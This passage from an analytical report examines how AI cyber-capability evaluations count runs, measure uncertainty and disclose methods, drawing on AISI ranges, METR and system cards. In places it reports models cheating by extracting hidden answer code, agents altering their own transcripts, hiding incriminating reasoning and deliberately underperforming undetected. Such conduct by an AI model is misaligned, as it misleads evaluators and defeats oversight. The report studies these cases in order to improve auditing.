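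Counting steps shows how far an unfinished run got. McFadyen and colleagues group the 32 steps into nine milestones. But the steps form a chain, so an agent stuck at step 10 usually fails every later step. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps over ten runs is therefore not equivalent to 220 successes in 320 independent trials, which would give a margin of error of only five percentage points. The shaded bands in AISI's charts show the range from the lowest to the highest run, so they tend to widen as testers add runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

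The newest range results are from December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a simulated company network with much stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished. If AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol ten times, the interval for its success rate is 0 to 28%, which does not overlap with either Astra model's interval.

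An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the problem was unrelated to the agent. If so, leaving the run out is reasonable. Counting it as a failure would give 11 successes in 12 runs, with an interval of 65–99%, which would barely change the conclusion.

A setup error had a larger effect because it gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The results are therefore good evidence about an attacker who is already inside the network, but weak evidence about one who starts outside. The 76–100% interval does not account for this error, which affected every run and would have affected any additional ones. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version, which will directly measure how much the extra access helped.

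Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That is probably right, since the Astra models finished a harder range more reliably. But the models were tested on different ranges, and a direct test would run Mythos Preview on Zero Energy.

### When the model and the harness change together

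The penetration-testing study by Lovelace and colleagues compares two generations of the PentestGPT harness. In the older one, the model plans the attack and a person enters its commands unchanged. The newer one works without a person. The older harness ran Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and the newer one ran Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows their results without the added memory on the two harder machines, Bob and Tr0ll.

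| | Older harness | Newer harness |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Bob 0 of 1, Tr0ll 0 of 2 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | Bob 3 of 3, Tr0ll 3 of 3 |

On Bob alone, the Wilson intervals are 0–79% and 44–100%, so results from that one machine are weak evidence. Over both machines, the totals are zero of three and six of six. If the two systems were equally good, a split that extreme would occur about 1% of the time. The newer system is therefore very likely better on these machines, but the study can't show whether the improvement comes from the model, the harness or the combination. Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge this and call their comparison descriptive.

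Testing the missing combinations of model and harness would help explain the gap, whereas more trials of the two combinations already tested would only measure it more precisely. If Kimi K2.5 solved both machines in the newer harness, the harness would account for most of the gap. Lovelace and colleagues propose running several models through one autonomous framework, which would isolate the model's effect within that framework. But the framework may suit one developer's models better than another's, so testing every model in at least two harnesses gives a more reliable answer. Lovelace and colleagues also call for a new target without a public walkthrough, because the models may have seen solutions to all three machines in training.

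The researchers counted a trial only if the target worked and the run ended because of the agent's own behaviour. This rightly excludes trials with crashed machines or lost connections. But the rules also exclude runs that reached their limit on turns or decisions while still making progress. Those runs are failures at the stated budget, and excluding them would make a slow agent look more successful than it is.

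### Teams under their own label

Real attackers share tools, buy stolen passwords and build on each other's break-ins. A test that isolates one agent leaves this out, so its score may understate the threat from an attacker who can run hundreds of agents at once.

This is a good reason to measure teams, as the declared-team arm does, but it does not justify reporting a team's result as one agent's ability. A developer deciding how many agents a customer may run at once needs both figures. A limit on simultaneous agents could stop many attackers if breaking into a hardened network takes several hundred agents working together, but it offers little protection if a single agent can do it.

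Reused tools belong in the second arm, where the notes can include working programs. A team result's label should give the number of agents, their combined budget, what they could share and what they had at the start. Evaluators should tell the agents that cooperation is allowed, because otherwise the result reflects both their skill as a team and their willingness to break the rules.

Each team counts as one observation, however many agents are in it. A test of 20 teams with five agents each has a sample size of 20. The July incident has a sample size of one, so it can't show how often another group of that size would succeed.

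### A few long runs, studied closely

Some capabilities are too expensive to measure in dozens of repeated runs. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for testing agents on a few long, realistic tasks and reading the records closely. People may step in to remove obstacles unrelated to the skill under test.

In their own trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. This took ten days and cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. People stepped in five times, but only once because of the agent's own error, when it lost track of login details it had been given. The records also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. Neither problem would have been visible in a pass/fail result.

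This approach is easiest to justify when the question is whether an agent can do something at all. A single documented success proves that the task is possible under that run's conditions, and it can warn defenders before the ability becomes common.

One success is very weak evidence of reliability, since the Wilson interval for one pass in one run is 21–100%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank models, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two different agents do. Human help also makes it harder to tell who did the work. Tasks on the live internet change and more information appears online, so a run next year would not be the same test.

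In something close to an open-world cyber evaluation, AISI staff used several frontier models over two weeks to search a staging copy of AISI's research platform for misconfigurations, and they found and fixed several real ones. This is good evidence that the models are useful to defenders on a working platform. It is much weaker evidence of what any one model would have found alone, because staff and several models worked together.

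In cybersecurity, a live target also puts other people's systems at risk. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a changing set based on newly disclosed flaws and current competitions. Long runs can supply tasks for the stable set. If an agent does something remarkable on day six, testers can rebuild the environment as it was just before and start 20 isolated agents from that point. The original run shows that the step is possible, and the new runs let testers estimate how often an agent manages it from there.

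## What evaluation reports should disclose

Even in a careful experiment, testers have to decide how to count the runs that went wrong. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), this decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time, whereas AISI's uses 80%. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three scoring rules.

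| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule assumes something about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes it would have failed all those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes it would have passed them all. Discarding them assumes it would have done about as well as it did on similar tasks where it did not cheat. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several especially informative long tasks, which is why the resulting interval is so wide.

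The spread is large because the long tasks largely determine the estimate. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds where it crosses 50%. In this invented example, an agent passes 95% of one-hour tasks. In 20 runs on eight-hour tasks, it passes 12 properly, cheats in five and fails three. If the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by the same amount d with each doubling of task length, the time horizon is

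h = 8 × 2^(L/d) hours

where L is the log-odds at eight hours.

| Treatment of the five runs | Pass rate at eight hours | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 12/20 (60%) | 11 hours |
| Discarded | 12/15 (80%) | 51 hours |
| Successes | 17/20 (85%) | 158 hours |

Five runs change the estimate by a factor of 14. The two higher estimates come from extending the curve far beyond the longest task, where a small change in slope has a large effect. METR had the same difficulty with its suite, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The suite is broader than cybersecurity, so none of the three figures measures hacking skill, but a cyber test with as much cheating would have the same problem.

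METR does not consider any of the figures robust. They depend on how well METR detected cheating and how it treated the cheating it found, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend in AI and on benchmark scores OpenAI shared. Publishing all three figures was still useful, because a reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would think GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing how much that depends on the scoring rule.

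### Why evaluators need transcripts

Without records of what the model did, METR would have had only the figure of over 270 hours. Kirgis and colleagues argue that any credible evaluation of agents must analyse such records. People use a score to infer that an agent has a skill, that the skill will carry over to real use and that the agent is safe to deploy, but a pass or fail alone cannot confirm any of these.

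Their main evidence comes from the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test that a do-nothing agent could partly pass. Using transcripts from 13 models, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. On average, models solved 20.8% of the full set in all five attempts, compared with 40.0% of the other 25 tasks. These figures imply an average of 1.6% on the flagged tasks, so removing them was bound to nearly double the score. The conclusion therefore depends on whether those tasks were faulty. A separate team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same ones, which is good support for that judgment.

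Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks is not enough, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Their argument is especially persuasive for cyber tests. Control tasks can show that false passes occur, but testers need transcripts to find out which passes are false.

Cost is a more serious objection, because a transcript can run to a million tokens, but reading one takes much less computation than producing it. If an agent takes 1,000 steps, adds 1,000 tokens at each step and rereads everything each time, it processes about 500 million tokens. A reviewer that reads the transcript three times processes three million. The saving in money is smaller than these numbers suggest, because caching repeated text lowers the cost of running the agent and human checking adds to the cost of the review.

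AI reviewers also make mistakes. Compared with the human review of τ-bench, GPT-5 missed two of the 25 faulty tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one. But GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, and Sonnet flagged nine. Deleting every task GPT-5 flagged would have removed almost half of the sound ones. AI reviewers can therefore help choose what people should read, but their findings should not be used to correct scores without human checks. Their instructions also limit what they can find. The τ-bench reviewers considered only failed runs, so they could not find false passes.

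Incomplete or false records are the hardest problem to fix. Some of OpenAI's July agents altered their own transcripts. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. Reports should therefore state how many transcripts are complete and whether the testers kept records from outside the agent's environment.

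### What developers and AISI disclose

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is fairly detailed, though more so for some tests than others. This table covers three of its cyber evaluations. "Not stated" means only that the text of the card's cyber section does not mention the item. OpenAI or its contractor may still have done the work or reported it elsewhere.

| Item | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | CyScenarioBench (run by Irregular) |
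|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 41 | 869 | 10 |
| Runs per task | 5 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Budget | Not stated | Token cap of unstated size, no time limit | Not stated |
| Solvability | Not stated, but Astra scored 100% | Not stated | Not stated, but Astra solved 9 |
| Network access | Not stated | Offline | No public internet |
| Shared services | Not stated | Package installation disabled, others not stated | Not stated |
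| Resets | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Excluded runs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scoring rule | Best progress over five runs | Flag plus a check of the route | Solved at least once, and average success |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's ExploitGym score as 42.4% without explaining whether an exploit had to use the supplied bug. A single sentence in the card removes much of that doubt by stating that a judge had to confirm that it did. If both documents describe the same runs, unintended passes probably did little to raise the score. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear, because the card doesn't state whether OpenAI reran the older model on the same offline version of the benchmark.

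In the card, OpenAI introduces its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model could do, which is hard to reconcile with its later warning that contamination may have inflated the ExploitBench scores. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled another from memory and used that one to take control. A score is a lower bound only if it includes no such passes. OpenAI also discloses that a new scoring metric and new infrastructure slightly raised ExploitBench scores, but doesn't separate the two effects.

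Some of the missing information would probably be easy to add. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its jailbreak tests in the same card. It also criticises an older test of AI research skills for including problems that could not be solved under test conditions, but the ExploitGym section does not mention that the benchmark's developers believe 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved.

These gaps matter more for comparing models than for OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity. Part of that threshold is whether a model can exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without human help. A documented success is direct evidence of this, and Astra succeeded against a browser and an operating-system kernel. OpenAI also discloses that Astra could use up to 64 subagents in these tests, so the results apply to that setup, and one agent working alone might do worse.

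The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model matched or exceeded Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Its paragraph on cyber results omits scores, run counts and budgets, which is normal for a summary, but the comparison depends on equal budgets and on how Anthropic treated shortcuts.

In its report on Mythos Preview, AISI states how many range runs it made, how many finished and how many steps were completed, and warns that the ranges had no active defenders. It also published the token budget. Three runs finished, which shows that the range was solvable. For the later Zero Energy range, AISI disclosed the interrupted run and the setup error, so readers can adjust the results for both.

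### Official guidance

The US standards institute NIST released a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers setting objectives, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are preliminary and voluntary, so the draft does not oblige developers to publish anything. A companion document, AI 800-3, offers statistical models for measuring uncertainty. NIST illustrates these with 22 AI models on three question-answering benchmarks, which do not involve agents that might interfere with one another on a shared server.

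An international network of government evaluators has also published a best-practice guide (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide does not cover tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. For questions such as how to configure a sandbox, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's AI 800-2 and a protocol by METR.

The most specific list comes from ISED, a Canadian government department in the same network. *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, though these do not account for faults such as a leaked password or an overloaded machine. Evaluators could report such faults under "limitations", but the list does not specifically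 mention shared services, resets or excluded runs.

In CAISI's guidance, Hamin and Edelman also recommend that each benchmark have standard expectations for what agents may and may not do. If one laboratory permits web searches and another forbids them, their scores on the same tasks are not comparable.

### A model disclosure for a 100-task test

This disclosure for an invented test adds the missing items to the official lists.

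| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how often one agent, working alone, can break into the targets |
| Model and harness | Exact versions of both, with the developer's cyber filters off |
| Runs | 5 per task, 500 in total |
| Budget | 50 million tokens and 24 hours per run; 4 runs reached the time limit |
| Solvability | 85 tasks have a working solution, 5 are impossible and 10 are uncertain |
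| Network access | No internet |
| Shared services | The model's own servers and a package store that agents can read but not change |
| Resets | New machine, flag and passwords for every run; no run's marker appeared in another |
| Excluded runs | A server fault stopped 6 runs on two tasks; testers discarded and reran all 10 runs of those tasks |
| Scoring rule | The agent must capture the flag by exploiting the assigned target |
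| Transcript review | An AI reviewer flagged 52 of 210 passes, and people confirmed 40 as unintended; people found no more in a random 50 of the other 158 |
| Control runs | 99 of 100 scripted solutions passed; none of 60 agent runs on repaired targets passed |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer paid for the test and reviewed the report for confidential details |

| Result | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
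| Raw passes, all tasks | 210 of 500 runs | 42% |
| Intended-route passes, all tasks | 170 of 500 runs | 34% |
| Intended-route passes, tasks with a working solution | 170 of 425 runs | 40% (95% interval 32–48%) |
| The same, if the agent could also have solved the tasks where it took a shortcut | 195 of 425 runs | 46% |
| Tasks with at least one intended-route pass | 55 of 85 tasks | 65% |

The best single estimate of individual capability is 40%. The 46% figure also counts the 25 unintended passes on tasks with a working solution, but not the 15 on impossible or uncertain tasks. If all ten uncertain tasks turn out to be solvable, the 40% estimate falls to 36%. Someone assessing danger should pay more attention to the 46% and 65% figures, while someone choosing a tool for defenders may prefer the 40% figure.

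The transcript review could still have missed some unintended passes. A random 50 of the 158 contained none, so probably no more than about seven remain. Seven more would lower the 40% to 38%, so better detection would not change the result much. METR could not offer the same reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI already reports adjusted results in another part of the Astra card. On one set of biology questions, Astra scored 63% as marked and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Publishing both scores shows readers how much the adjustment changes the result.

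### Confidential details and outside checks

Some cyber results cannot be made public. OpenAI withholds the names of the products in its browser and operating-system tests because some systems may still be unpatched. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous datasets, methods that would help attackers, and test questions that could end up in training data. It suggests giving the public enough to understand the result, trusted bodies more detail under controls, and developers the findings they need to make repairs.

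Almost nothing in the disclosure would help an attacker. The number of runs, the reset procedure and the reasons for exclusions reveal no vulnerabilities. Developers may have commercial reasons to withhold a token budget, since it can indicate how they run their models. If so, they could publish a range and give an outside evaluator the exact figure.

The evaluator would also need access to the evidence. As soon as testing ends, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of every transcript and of the full list of runs. The fingerprints would not reveal the contents, but they would let the evaluator check later that nobody had changed or removed a file. They cannot show that the transcripts were accurate to begin with, so the evaluator should also compare the transcripts with network and server records.

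The evaluator should choose transcripts at random, unlike in METR's investigation of the July runs, where OpenAI selected most of them. In the invented test, if eight of the 170 passes were wrongly labelled, a random sample of 50 would have a 94% chance of including at least one. The evaluator can then replay some of the exploits on clean copies of the targets to confirm that the exploits work, and rerun a random set of tasks on its own servers, with new flags, to test whether the agent can find them again without help.

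Independent bodies can also keep tasks that no developer has seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that tests models on hidden data. The programme will start with models that process images and text, so it does not yet cover cyber agents.

Outside evaluators should also disclose the conditions of their access. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning and to a version without safeguards, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to their review. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
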